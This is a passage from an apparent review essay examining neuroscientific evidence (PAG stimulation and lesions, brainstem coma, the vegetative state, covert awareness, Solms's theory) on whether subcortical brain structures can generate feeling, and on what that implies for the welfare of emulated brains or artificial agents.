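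Reports like these are rare in recent work. Del-Ben and Graeff cite one exception, a study by Alexander Green and colleagues of patients with electrodes implanted in the PAG to treat nerve pain. Stimulation through the more dorsal electrodes raised blood pressure, and two patients with dorsal electrodes reported nausea, sweating and anxiety.

Some patients have pleasant sensations instead. *Stimulation of the human periaqueductal gray induces threat bradycardia* (Klaassen, de Voogd and colleagues, 2026) describes a 53-year-old man who had had severe arm pain since a motorcycle accident at 25. When surgeons tested his electrode during the operation, he felt a pleasant warmth in the painful shoulder, arm and hand. His electrode was also in the dorsal part of the PAG, so the column alone does not predict what a person will feel.

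The most detailed human account comes from stimulating a nearby structure, the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that is part of the basal ganglia. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Ten days after surgery, her doctors tested each contact on her electrodes. Within five seconds after they switched on the lowest contact on the left, her face showed profound sadness. She began to cry and said, "I no longer wish to live, to see anything, hear anything, feel anything." She said she was not in pain.

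Her despair lifted less than 90 seconds after the doctors turned the current off. For the next five minutes she was mildly elated, joking with the examiner and playfully pulling his tie. She remembered the whole episode.

The doctors repeated the stimulation on two later days without telling her when the current was real. Real stimulation brought the depression back both times, and sham stimulation had no effect. The depression came on both when her movement was poor and when medication had improved it, so her Parkinson's symptoms did not explain it. This is strong evidence that a small change in midbrain activity caused her depression.

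The case is weaker evidence about where the misery arose. Eight months after the operation, Bejjani and colleagues scanned the patient's brain during stimulation. She again felt sad, though less severely, and felt as if her body were being sucked into a black hole. Blood flow rose in the left orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes), the right parietal lobe, the left amygdala, the thalamus and part of the basal ganglia. The researchers suggest that stimulation changed signals from the substantia nigra to the thalamus, and that this change then affected the frontal cortex.

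The effect is also uncommon. None of the other 19 patients treated at the same center became depressed when the doctors tested their electrodes. Differences in anatomy or exact electrode position could explain this. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* describes another patient with Parkinson's disease, who suddenly became afraid when the current reached the substantia nigra.

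Electrical stimulation is an imprecise way to find the source of a feeling. It can affect axons that only pass through the area, and Bejjani and colleagues could not tell whether it had excited the fibers or blocked them. Current applied near the PAG can also spread to neighboring regions. The patients' reports show that stimulation in and around the midbrain can cause intense feelings in a person with an intact brain, but we cannot use them to identify a small group of cells that would have the same feelings if emulated alone.

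### What happens when the PAG is destroyed

The PAG is hard to destroy without damaging the tissue around it. In *Effects of Lesions of the Periaqueductal Gray Matter in the Cat* (1942), Bailey and Davis solved this problem by passing an electrode through the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled space behind the brainstem, and up into the aqueduct. They then destroyed the gray matter around the aqueduct with an electric current and checked the damage under a microscope.

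Two decades later, Cox and Valenstein used six rats to test whether animals with severe PAG damage would still work for rewarding stimulation and escape from unpleasant stimulation (*The effect of extensive mesencephalic central gray lesions*, 1966).

| Study | Animals | Damage to the PAG | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and Davis | Cats | Slight | Snarled and struck at nothing while ignoring real objects; behavior could return to normal after about a day |
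| Bailey and Davis | Cats | Extensive | Lay limp and silent, never fed themselves, and barely reacted to normally painful stimuli |
| Cox and Valenstein | Two rats | 90–100% of the upper half | Pressed a lever 70 and 95 times a minute for rewarding stimulation |
| Cox and Valenstein | Four rats | 90–100% of the upper half in three, 80% in one | Escaped unpleasant stimulation in less than 1.5 seconds on average |

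In Bailey and Davis's experiments, cats behaved normally if the electrode entered the aqueduct but delivered no current. Damage outside the PAG caused only movement problems, unless it extended too far forward, which made the cats catatonic. The collapse after extensive PAG damage was therefore not a general effect of midbrain surgery.

The cats that survived for a few days could right themselves, and some walked slowly when prodded, so the cats were not simply paralyzed. But they did nothing on their own and paid no attention to their surroundings. Bailey and Davis compared their state to akinetic mutism, in which a person lies awake but neither speaks nor moves.

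Sal-Sarria and colleagues cite Bailey and Davis's work as evidence that extensive PAG damage abolishes nearly all behavioral signs of consciousness. They add that damage confined to the PAG can leave an animal awake but with a blank stare and no emotional expression. In their account, the ascending arousal system keeps the animal awake, and the PAG adds feeling to that wakefulness.

The cats' behavior is consistent with that account, but they may instead have lost the ability to start actions. An animal with that deficit would not approach food or cry out, whatever it felt, and the cats had no other way to report whether the stimuli still hurt. The PAG helps produce vocalization and defensive movement, so we should expect an animal that loses its outputs to be silent and still.

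The results in rats are harder to reconcile with the view that the whole PAG is necessary for feeling. Cox and Valenstein used the same kind of evidence as Panksepp and found that rats with PAG damage still treated some stimulation as rewarding and some as unpleasant. They responded about as readily as undamaged rats with similar electrodes. Cox and Valenstein also cite a study by Skultety in which cats with PAG lesions still escaped.

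But the rats kept the lower part of the PAG, and the unpleasant stimulation was applied there, behind the damaged area. The remaining tissue may have been enough to make the stimulation unpleasant. The rewarding stimulation was in the septum, a forebrain region connected to the hypothalamus, and a reward system there might not need the PAG. Cox and Valenstein also mention earlier lesion studies that found weaker reactions to painful stimuli applied to the body.

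If working for a reward or escaping a punishment is evidence of feeling, these experiments suggest that a subcortical system can keep some valence without most of its upper PAG. Leaving that part out of a subcortical emulation would then be a poor safeguard. The results in cats also suggest that an emulation with severe PAG damage might show no distress because it could no longer express any.

### The survival-circuit objection

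Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who has long studied how rats learn about threats, thinks Panksepp inferred feeling from behavior too quickly. He calls the relevant structures survival circuits, which detect danger and coordinate the body's response. *Volition and control in law and in brain science* quotes his view that conscious fear comes about through "different processes that involve different [neural] circuits."

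On LeDoux's account, a person feels afraid when networks in the cortex represent the situation as dangerous to that person. These networks draw on signals from survival circuits, sensations from the body, and memories of what danger means. On this view, stimulating the PAG can cause fear by starting this process, but activity in the PAG is not itself the feeling of fear.

*Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"*, which LeDoux co-wrote, applies this objection to Panksepp. It describes him as positing a system for the subjective experience of fear in rats and humans, based on evidence that the amygdala and PAG control defensive behavior in rats. This omits part of his argument, which also relied on reward, punishment and reports from patients. But the objection still applies to his conclusion, because a circuit can cause a feeling without being the place where the feeling arises.

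Paul and colleagues give an independent reason to think behavior and feeling can occur separately. They describe emotion as a loose combination of feeling, thought, readiness to act, outward expression and bodily change. These parts often occur together, but some can occur without the others. *Recent Advancements Surrounding the Role of the Periaqueductal Gray* reports that human PAG activity rises as a virtual predator or a tarantula comes closer, and that PAG responses to unpleasant pictures coincide with a slowing heart rate. These findings link the PAG to defensive reactions, but they don't show which part of the emotion it produces.

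Klaassen and colleagues came close to testing the separation in a person. Their patient saw two pictures of faces and knew he might receive an uncomfortable shock during one but never during the other. When the PAG stimulator was off, his heart rate hardly differed between the two pictures. When it was on, his heart rate was about 4 beats a minute lower during the threatening picture than during the safe one. Yet his ratings of fear and anxiety stayed low throughout.

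That looks like a defensive reaction without added fear, as LeDoux would expect, but the study provides only limited evidence. The patient rated his fear just before the task and filled in an anxiety questionnaire before and after it, so nobody measured what he felt when the threatening picture appeared. The current was weak, and part of the difference came from a faster heartbeat during the safe picture.

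The experiment also had only one participant, and the session without stimulation always came first. A second session with stimulation at the edge of the PAG produced a similar difference in heart rate, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. The two effects did not differ significantly. Klaassen and colleagues think some current from the edge may have reached the PAG.

### Stimulation with and without a cortex

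Stimulating the PAG in an intact brain cannot settle whether terror arises there or in the cortex, because the patient should report terror in either case. The PAG could produce the terror itself and then send a signal to the parts of the brain that support speech, or it could activate the cortex, which then produces the terror. The scan of Bejjani's patient illustrates the problem, since the midbrain stimulation was accompanied by changes in both cortical and subcortical activity.

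More precise timing would help only a little, because the cortex could respond within a fraction of a second and a person takes much longer to notice and describe a feeling. Even a recording showing that the PAG became active first would fit both views, since the PAG was stimulated directly.

A better experiment would stimulate the PAG while temporarily suppressing part of the cortex. If patients still reported terror with the relevant prefrontal areas suppressed, that would be strong evidence against LeDoux's version of the cortex-centered view. Defenders of other versions could still locate the feeling in another cortical area. Suppressing the whole cortex would be a more general test, but the patient would then be unable to report what they felt.

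Panksepp replied with evidence from animals without a cortex. If the cortex creates the feeling, removing it should leave only emotional movements, with nothing to make the animal seek or avoid whatever triggers them. But decorticate animals keep much of their emotional behavior, and young decorticate rats still play. In the early 1970s, Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély went further and removed most of the forebrain above the thalamus in rats. The rats still learned to make simple movements, such as raising the head or tail, when rewarded with stimulation of the hypothalamus.

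Those rats are evidence that an animal doesn't need a cortex to learn from reward. Their learning also makes it harder to dismiss emotional behavior after the cortex is removed as a set of fixed reflexes. It doesn't show that the reward felt good, because some learning from good and bad outcomes happens without a brain.

James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats so that signals from the hind legs could not reach the brain. They then shocked one group on a hind leg whenever the leg hung down, and these rats learned to keep it raised. Rats that received the same shocks regardless of leg position did not learn this. The lower spinal cord had learned to avoid a harmful stimulus, but few people would conclude that it was suffering.

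A defender of Panksepp can fairly answer that holding up one leg is far simpler than what a brainstem can do. But then evidence that a decorticate animal can learn one movement would not be enough. We would want to know whether it could learn several ways to get the same reward, give up a small reward to escape something unpleasant, and change its choice when the trade-off changed. Those abilities would be hard to explain as adjustments to a single reflex.

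LeDoux could still say that even flexible behavior does not prove feeling. But he could say the same about a normal rat, which cannot describe its feelings either. As with the children born without most of their cortex, the dispute depends on whether one attributes feeling to ordinary mammals because of how they behave or, like Michel, partly because of how their brains are organized.

### Models of escape and aggression

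Researchers have already built computer models of some of the circuits that Panksepp assigned to FEAR and RAGE. The models are based on recordings from living mice and reproduce some features of emotional behavior surprisingly well.

In *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, Dominic Evans and colleagues (2018) studied how mice decide to flee from a dark spot that expands overhead like an approaching bird. The higher the contrast of the spot, the more likely the mice were to run for shelter and the faster they ran. This was accounted for by a simple model in which escape starts once the level of threat exceeds a threshold and is more vigorous the further the threat rises above it.

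Evans and colleagues then found a midbrain mechanism for the threshold. Neurons in the superior colliculus became more active as the threat grew more obvious. Their connections to neurons in the dorsal PAG are weak and unreliable, so a little activity in the colliculus usually has no effect. When activity is strong, input to the PAG builds up because neurons in the colliculus excite each other and their connections to the PAG temporarily strengthen with repeated use. Once this input is large enough, the PAG neurons fire and the mouse runs.

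Threat signals also reach the PAG from the hypothalamus. Wang, Schuette and colleagues (2021), in *Dorsal premammillary projection to periaqueductal gray controls escape vigor*, identified a pathway from a hypothalamic nucleus that affects how vigorously mice flee from innate and learned threats. A model that included only the route from the colliculus would omit this influence.

The threshold model explains a sudden decision, but fear and anger can outlast the event that caused them. David Anderson's group at the California Institute of Technology has studied this persistence in part of the hypothalamus that controls aggression in male mice. Aditya Nair and colleagues (2023) recorded many neurons there and fitted a model to their combined activity. They found that one pattern built up as an encounter escalated toward attack and then faded very slowly.

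The mathematics of this slow fading is simple. Let *x* be the strength of the pattern, and suppose that at each time step

*x*(next) = λ · *x*(now) + input.

If λ is well below 1, the pattern fades almost as soon as the input stops, but if λ is very close to 1, the pattern persists and each new input adds to it. With steps of a tenth of a second, a λ of 0.9 gives a decay time of about 1 second, and a λ of 0.998 gives about 50 seconds. Nair and colleagues found a decay time of more than 50 seconds, and it was longer in more aggressive mice. Mathematicians call the resulting set of nearly stable states a line attractor, because the system can stay close to any point along a line.

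Amit Vinograd and colleagues in the same group (2024) directly tested whether the neurons work as the model describes. They used light to activate selected neurons in mice that were watching other mice fight. When they activated neurons that contributed to the slow pattern, the effects of successive pulses added up and persisted. When they pushed the activity off the line, it quickly returned. This is good evidence that the attractor is a property of the circuit and not just of the model fitted to it.

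Anderson and the psychologist Ralph Adolphs had earlier proposed several general features of emotional states, including persistence, variation in intensity, valence, and the ability to affect many kinds of behavior. The line attractor accounts for the first two but not for valence, because nothing in the equation makes a high value of *x* good or bad for the animal. Anderson's group found another line attractor in the hypothalamus of female mice during mating, where it tracked their sexual receptivity, so the same mathematics can describe states that Panksepp would assign to RAGE and to LUST.

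Both kinds of model also leave out most of the animal. The escape model has a threat signal, a threshold and an output that controls running, and the attractor model has a lasting state that rises and falls in intensity. Neither includes an ascending arousal system, signals from the heart and gut, or the PAG's pain pathways. They also don't connect fear and aggression to hunger, so they can't show one need outweighing another. The models aren't emulations, because the researchers chose the equations to match behavior or recorded activity rather than measured wiring.

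Neither LeDoux's nor Panksepp's account gives much reason to worry about these models as they stand. On LeDoux's account, they have no feelings because they contain nothing like the cortical networks that represent danger to oneself. On Panksepp's, they lack most of the subcortical system in which feeling is supposed to arise. The two accounts would have different implications if someone joined detailed models of the colliculus, hypothalamus, PAG and arousal system, connected them to a simulated body, and kept the threat signal on while blocking every escape.

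Even a complete wiring diagram might not be enough to build that system. George Mountoufaris and colleagues (2024), also in Anderson's group, disrupted the aggression circuit's receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, chemical messengers that act more slowly than ordinary signals between neurons. The line attractor broke down and the mice became less aggressive. An emulation that copied the connections but omitted these messengers might react to a threat and then lose the state as soon as the threat was gone.

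## Brainstem damage, coma and the vegetative state

A small stroke in the brainstem can put a person in a coma, yet a patient can stay conscious after surgeons remove a whole cerebral hemisphere. Defenders of the subcortical view have long relied on this contrast. The vegetative state seems to count against them, because many vegetative patients have a working brainstem and open their eyes every day but show no sign of awareness. If the upper brainstem can sustain feeling by itself, we should expect at least some of these patients to feel something.

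### How the brainstem wakes the forebrain

Moruzzi and Magoun worked with lightly anesthetized cats, whose EEGs showed slow, regular waves like those of sleep. When they passed a current through the core of the brainstem, the EEGs changed to the fast, irregular activity of an alert animal. They proposed that a noise or a touch normally wakes an animal by exciting this region, which activates the cortex through the hypothalamus and thalamus. In the later lesion experiments, Magoun and his collaborators damaged the fibers that run upward from this region in cats and macaques.

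Berlucchi and Marzi (2019), in *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, recount how the neurosurgeon John French, who worked with Magoun, extended these results to people. He studied a few patients who had long been unconscious. Some had damage at the top of the brainstem, some in the fibers above it, and some throughout the cortex. French noticed that his patients occasionally lay awake with their eyes open but showed no awareness. He therefore advised against calling the arousal system a center of consciousness, since it acts only through its effects on other structures.

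Several arousal systems work in parallel. Cell groups in the brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain (at the base of the brain, in front of the hypothalamus) release noradrenaline, serotonin, acetylcholine, histamine and other messengers. In animals, each system can sustain wakefulness by itself, and the animal can do without any one of them except the system that releases orexin, a hypothalamic messenger whose absence causes narcolepsy. Orexin also helps coordinate the other systems, so their combined activity can change with the animal's emotions and needs.

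Some of Penfield's contemporaries compared the arousal system to the janitors who heat a university's classrooms. Berlucchi and Marzi think the comparison understates the system's role. A janitor who heats only some rooms affects which classes can meet, though not what anyone teaches in them. In the same way, the arousal systems could influence what a person experiences without being part of the experience. A simulated arousal drive that supplied one constant input would not reproduce this influence.

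*The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* (Sattin, Leonardi and Picozzi, 2019) describes a study in which Pillay and colleagues stimulated part of the pons in anesthetized rats for three seconds every minute and then flashed lights at them. The stimulation activated the cortex and increased the integration of information in two cortical areas. So a crude electrical input can produce some of the arousal system's effects, although the experiment could not show whether the rats saw the flashes.

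### Where a stroke causes coma

Many brainstem strokes do not cause coma. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, Parvizi and Damasio (2003) mapped the damage in 47 patients and found that coma depended on whether the stroke had affected the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem.

| Patients | Outcome | Location of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | No coma | Outside the tegmentum |
| 9 | No coma | A very small part of the tegmentum, on one side |
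| 4 | Coma | The tegmentum of the pons |
| 5 | Coma | The tegmentum of the upper pons and midbrain |

Seven of the nine comatose patients had damage on both sides. The area where their lesions overlapped most contains several arousal cell groups, including the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline.

The four patients with damage only in the pons matter most for the subcortical view. They were in a coma although their strokes had spared the midbrain, including the PAG and the superior colliculus, so an undamaged midbrain is not enough to keep a person responsive. A defender of the subcortical view can answer that the midbrain, like the cortex, needs input from the pons to work. That is plausible, but an emulated midbrain might then need an arousal drive too. A model cut off at the lower edge of the midbrain could be equivalent to a patient in a coma.

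Fischer, Boes and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, compared 12 lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not. They found that coma was associated with damage to a small region toward the back and side of the upper pons. They then searched brain scans of healthy people for cortical areas whose activity was linked to this region's, and identified one in the insula and one in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. In patients with disorders of consciousness, the link between these two areas was disrupted more than other brain networks were.

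This fits the idea that the brainstem enables a cortical network to produce experience. It fits equally well with the centrencephalic hypothesis, in which consciousness requires the brainstem and cortex to interact. Correlated activity cannot show which of the connected regions produces experience.

A small critical region may still contain more than one critical cell group. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* attributes coma to combined damage to several arousal nuclei. It also describes an experiment in which researchers cut off the blood supply to these nuclei in animals without harming the cortex or thalamus. As the animals came out of coma, the connections between the arousal nuclei and other subcortical structures strengthened, which suggests that recovery involves more than restoring cortical activity.

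### A wiring map from three human brains

Until recently, most knowledge of the arousal system's wiring came from animals. For *Multimodal MRI reveals brainstem connections that sustain wakefulness in human consciousness* (2024), Edlow, Olchanyi and colleagues scanned the brains of three people who had died without neurological disease. They used diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibers by the direction water moves along them. They also stained thin sections of tissue to identify the arousal cell groups.

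The map shows pathways that link arousal groups in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and basal forebrain to each other and to the default mode network, a set of cortical areas most active when a person is at rest. Edlow and colleagues associate the arousal network with wakefulness and the default mode network with awareness. In scans of living people, the most widely connected arousal group was the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that produces dopamine.

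The map is not the kind of wiring diagram an emulation would need. PsyPost's *Mapping human consciousness* points out that three brains are a small sample and that the connections are inferred, because the scans could not follow individual axons.

Separate evidence also points to the importance of the dopamine hub, the ventral tegmental area. *Dopaminergic brainstem disconnection is common to pharmacological and pathological consciousness perturbation* reports that this area disconnects from the default mode network both in sedated people and in patients with disorders of consciousness. Greater disconnection went with greater breakdown of the default mode network itself. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Brain Imaging Study Reveals Connections Critical to Human Consciousness* (2024), Edlow's team was running trials that stimulate the arousal network in comatose patients. Success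 would be medically valuable but would not settle where experience arises, because the stimulation would wake the cortex and the brainstem together.

### Missing hemispheres and absence seizures

Merker reports that Penfield and Jasper also argued against the cortex as the sole seat of consciousness by observing that removing an entire hemisphere deprives a patient of certain information and abilities, but not of consciousness. Such a patient still has the other hemisphere, however. Tucker, Luu and Johnson (2022), in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of implicit and explicit memory in the process of consciousness*, note that the patients' consciousness was unimpaired at least in the surgeon's impression. This caution is reasonable, because a conversation during surgery could miss a subtle change.

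Some cortical injuries do cause unconsciousness. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compares 16 people who lost consciousness for a long time, 91 who lost it briefly and 64 who never lost it. The lesions that caused unconsciousness tended to lie in areas whose activity normally falls when activity rises in the brainstem region associated with coma. No single damaged spot in the cortex predicted the outcome. The paper inferred the connections from scans of 1,000 other people, so the finding concerns typical brains. Still, it is evidence that consciousness depends on how the cortex and brainstem work together, as Penfield and Jasper thought.

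Penfield and Jasper found further support in absence seizures, which a person may not know about afterward. The EEG shows about three large discharges a second, starting in both hemispheres at the same time, from the first abnormal spike. They inferred that the discharge came from a central source connected equally to both sides.

During an absence seizure, some people continue what they were doing or even speak automatically. Speech requires organized activity in the cortex, so organized cortical activity does not guarantee consciousness. Most cortex-centered theorists can accept this, because they hold that only some kinds of cortical activity produce experience. The memory gap is also ambiguous, since a person could have an experience and immediately forget it. Berlucchi and Marzi note that some patients may retain minimal consciousness during these seizures.

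Later work complicated the claim about the source. Hanneke Meeren and colleagues (2002) recorded from a strain of rats with similar seizures and found that the discharges started in a patch of the cortex and then spread, with the cortex and thalamus driving each other. In absence seizures, consciousness lapses when the cortex and the structures below it fall into an abnormal rhythm together, so these seizures are poor evidence that consciousness arises in the brainstem.

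### Awake without signs of awareness

Bryan Jennett and Fred Plum named the persistent vegetative state in 1972. Their patients' behavior suggested that the cortex was not working, whether the injury was in the cortex, in the structures below it, or in both. Plum also helped establish the division of consciousness into arousal, which he assigned to the brainstem and the structures just above it, and content, which he assigned to the cortex. The cortex-centered view is still largely based on this division.

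The best-known patient was Karen Ann Quinlan, a young American whose heart and breathing stopped in 1975 and who died ten years later without regaining consciousness. The pathologists who examined her brain found the worst damage in the thalamus, which was extensively scarred on both sides, although they had expected to find it in the cortex. The cortex was also scarred, mainly toward the back. The brainstem was relatively intact, and the arousal groups in the brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain were undamaged.

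The pathologists concluded that the thalamus is critical for awareness and may matter less for arousal. Havton, Ohara and colleagues objected in a letter, *The Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, that the report's microscopic analysis was entirely qualitative. Without measurements, the pathologists could have underestimated the loss of cortical tissue, which would make the thalamus look more important than it was.

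Larger studies suggest that Quinlan's thalamic damage was not unusual. Adams, Graham and Jennett (2000), in *The neuropathology of the vegetative state after an acute brain insult*, examined the brains of 49 patients. Of the 35 with head injuries, 28 had an abnormal thalamus and 25 had the more severe grades of diffuse axonal injury, in which nerve fibers tear throughout the white matter beneath the cortex. Only 13 of them had damage to the cortex from lack of blood. All 14 patients without head injuries had thalamic damage. In a few brains, the cortex and brainstem looked normal, but these still had profound damage to the white matter, the thalamus or both.

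*Neuropathology in vegetative and severely disabled patients after head injury* (2001) compares 35 vegetative patients with 30 who were severely disabled but not vegetative. The disabled patients had more bruising of the cortex and less diffuse axonal injury, so losing the connections between brain regions seems to harm awareness more than localized damage to the cortex does. *Recovery of consciousness after severe brain injury* likewise identifies cell death in the thalamus as the common finding, sometimes without widespread cell death in the cortex.

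Lutkenhoff (2015) used brain scans to measure shrinkage of subcortical structures in 143 living patients with disorders of consciousness and 96 healthy volunteers. The patients' capacity for willful behavior was related to shrinkage of the thalamus, while their level of arousal was related to shrinkage of other subcortical regions.

Even cortex that survives in these patients may not work normally. Berlucchi and Marzi describe experiments in which researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the head and recorded the cortex's response. In healthy people who are awake, the pulse sets off a complex pattern of activity that spreads. In awake vegetative patients, intact cortical circuits tended to fall silent after the pulse, as they do in sleep. One possible reason is that torn fibers no longer deliver enough input from the arousal systems.

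The vegetative state is therefore the closest adult condition to a working brainstem under a cortex that is present but disabled. Children with hydranencephaly seem more responsive than vegetative patients, possibly because most of them have a thalamus, while most vegetative patients have a badly damaged one. If the thalamus does explain the difference, a model that joined a thalamus to an emulated brainstem would pose a larger welfare risk than a model of the brainstem alone.

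### Patients who can respond without moving

Some patients who appear vegetative are conscious. *Consensus on covert awareness* notes that doctors can misdiagnose nearly 40% of patients when they don't use sensitive tests. In 2006 researchers asked a young woman diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis, and her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers. In a later study of 54 patients, two diagnosed as vegetative and three diagnosed as minimally conscious succeeded at the same task. One patient answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining movement for one answer and a place for the other.

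The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), included 353 adults at six centers. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 25% showed a brain response on functional MRI (fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain) or EEG. A brain response without a visible one is called cognitive motor dissociation. The 241 included people in a coma or a minimally conscious state, so 25% is not the rate for vegetative patients alone.

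The true rate could be higher or lower. The tests miss many conscious people, since only 38% of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands also did so on fMRI or EEG. But Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024) cautions against generalizing from the figure, because many families had contacted the researchers after hearing about the study.

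Tests for covert command-following can also produce false positives. One widely cited EEG result depended on treating repeated trials within a block as independent, which can make chance patterns look significant. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* runs the published methods on recordings from patients who were given no instructions, so any response the methods detect must be a false positive.

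Covert awareness weakens the argument from the vegetative state, because some patients whom doctors thought unaware were conscious but didn't show it in their behavior. But it gives little direct support to the subcortical view that consciousness can survive without the cortex. A patient who understands a request and imagines playing tennis for half a minute is using the cortex, and researchers detect the response by measuring cortical activity.

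If the subcortical view is right, the tests also measure the wrong ability, because a person could feel raw pain or fear without the language needed to follow an instruction. Such a person would fail both at the bedside and in the scanner. Vegetative patients sometimes grimace, cry or smile without an obvious cause. Most neurologists regard these behaviours as reflexes, but a negative command test is no evidence that they are reflexes.

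### A brainstem deprived of cortical input

Merker accepts that massive damage to the cortex on both sides usually leaves an adult in a vegetative state, but he denies that this shows consciousness arises in the cortex. The brainstem normally receives a great deal of input from the cortex, so destroying the cortex also disrupts the brainstem. The patient's brainstem might have been able to support feeling before the injury but be too disrupted to do so afterward.

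A sudden loss of cortex can disable surviving structures more severely than an early or gradual loss, so the reply is plausible. It would also help explain why children who never had much cortex can be more responsive than adults who lose theirs. But unresponsive adults seem to be the best test of the subcortical view. Counting responsive children in its favor while discounting these adults requires independent evidence that the adults' brainstems are malfunctioning. Quinlan's brainstem looked relatively intact under the microscope, but an autopsy cannot show how it worked while she was alive.

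Researchers could help test Merker's reply by comparing recordings of brainstem responses to sounds, touch and mildly unpleasant stimuli in vegetative adults and in children with hydranencephaly. If the responses were much weaker in the adults, his reply would gain support. If they were similar, defenders of the subcortical view would have to say either that the adults feel something or that the children's behavior is misleading.

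Merker's reply implies that a midbrain copied from an adult mouse and emulated without the cortex would resemble the injured adult more than the child, because its circuits had developed to receive cortical input and would lose it all at once. The emulation might therefore do very little and feel nothing, but an artificial substitute for the missing input could change this.

### Solms's theory of feeling

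Solms argues that arousal is itself a kind of feeling, whereas most accounts treat it as something that comes before experience. His theory, which he developed partly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from the fact that an animal must keep its temperature, oxygen, salt and blood sugar within narrow limits to stay alive.

For each of these needs, the brain predicts the signals it should receive from the body and compares them with the signals that arrive. The difference is a prediction error. Reflexes and habits correct most errors before the animal feels anything. A person at rest adjusts their breathing without noticing. But if the room fills with smoke, the usual adjustment fails, the error grows, and the person feels a desperate need for air.

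The person may also be hungry and tired. They can't meet every need at once, and they can't treat the needs as a single total to reduce, because no amount of food makes up for a lack of oxygen. The brain therefore has to prioritize one of them.

Part of that decision depends on precision, the confidence the brain places in a signal. In statistics, precision is one divided by the variance, so a noisy signal has low precision. If *e* is the size of an error and π is its precision, then the weight of the error is

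π × *e*².

Suppose hunger produces an error of 3 with a precision of 1, and lack of air produces an error of 2 with a precision of 4. The weights are 9 and 16, so the need for air takes priority even though its error is smaller. These numbers are illustrative, and on Solms's account the ranking also depends on what the surroundings allow the animal to do.

According to Solms, the ranking happens mainly in the PAG, where signals about unmet needs converge. The arousal system then adjusts precision by releasing neuromodulators, which make some neurons respond more strongly to their inputs than others. In his theory, feeling is what this adjustment is like for the animal. The animal can identify the need from the feeling's quality, such as hunger or suffocation, and can tell from its valence whether things are getting better or worse. It can then improvise when it has no reflex or habit for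 the situation.

The theory gives feeling a job, which many theories do not. It also explains coma after brainstem damage, but so does the cortex-centered view.

The hardest part of the theory to defend is the last step, from ranking needs to feeling them. Aircraft navigation systems weight errors by precision, and nobody thinks they feel anything. Solms can reply that a navigation system has no needs of its own and doesn't have to stay alive. A robot that balanced its battery charge against the temperature of its motors would come closer to meeting his conditions. Anyone who accepts the theory therefore has a reason to be careful about building such a robot, though someone who finds it absurd that the robot might suffer has a reason to think the theory leaves something out.

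### Building an agent on the theory

Solms takes the possibility seriously. In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), he set out a plan to build an artificial agent that would have to meet several needs in an unpredictable environment. *Planning to Learn* (2023), by Rowan Hodson, Solms and others, describes related work on a simulated agent. The agent had to keep finding resources whose availability changed, and it sometimes had to choose between collecting a resource and gathering information. Agents that planned for what they would learn outperformed those using several established methods.

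The paper is about planning and doesn't test whether the agent feels anything, but it shows that researchers can program competing needs and uncertainty without copying any brain. If Solms is right that feeling consists in a certain way of managing needs, a small agent of this general kind could eventually pose a welfare risk that an evaluator checking for brain structures would miss. But if feeling also requires the particular circuits of the brainstem, such an agent poses no welfare risk.

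### Pairing arousal with the periaqueductal gray

Sal-Sarria and colleagues defend a more anatomical version, in which the ascending arousal system and the PAG together form the minimal neural architecture for sentience. Both structures are small. Even together, the human brainstem, thalamus, hypothalamus and striatum (the largest part of the basal ganglia) contain only about 700 million neurons, according to Sattin and colleagues, which is less than 1% of the brain's total.

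The vegetative state is a serious problem for this proposal. Autopsies of vegetative patients mainly find damage to the thalamus and white matter, although Sal-Sarria and colleagues liken the blank stare of animals with PAG lesions to unresponsive wakefulness, as if PAG damage explained both. If a patient's arousal system and PAG both work, the proposal implies that the patient feels something, whatever the state of the cortex. Its defenders can accept that conclusion, in which case many patients whom doctors regard as unaware may need pain relief. Or they can reply, as Merker does, that the two structures also need suitable input, but then the arousal system and PAG alone are not the minimal architecture.

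Development is another case in which the brainstem works before the cortex does. Sal-Sarria and colleagues report that the human brainstem has its basic structure by the middle of pregnancy, while the cortex matures much later. They suggest that a primitive form of feeling may emerge in the third trimester. *High Resolution Postmortem MRI Discovers Developing Structural Connectivity* supports part of this timeline. It maps the arousal network in seven fetal, infant and adult brains and finds that the ventral tegmental area and one of the serotonin groups are already hubs in the fetus. But the network's connections extend further toward the front of the brain during the first year after conception, so a cortex-centered theorist can read the same maps as evidence that the arousal system is not yet fully connected to the cortex.

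### The Damasios on signals from the body

Antonio and Hanna Damasio also trace consciousness to feeling, but they put more weight on the body. On their account, as Sal-Sarria and colleagues present it, the first conscious states are homeostatic feelings such as hunger, pain and being too cold. They let the animal experience how well its body is doing. The upper brainstem is essential to these feelings because it receives signals from the body and helps regulate it.

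Four of the nine comatose patients in Parvizi and Damasio's stroke study developed a dangerously high temperature without any infection and died. Their lesions overlapped most in the core of the pons. This fits the idea that consciousness and bodily regulation share mechanisms, but it doesn't establish it. Functions lie close together in the pons, so one stroke can easily destroy two that are unrelated.

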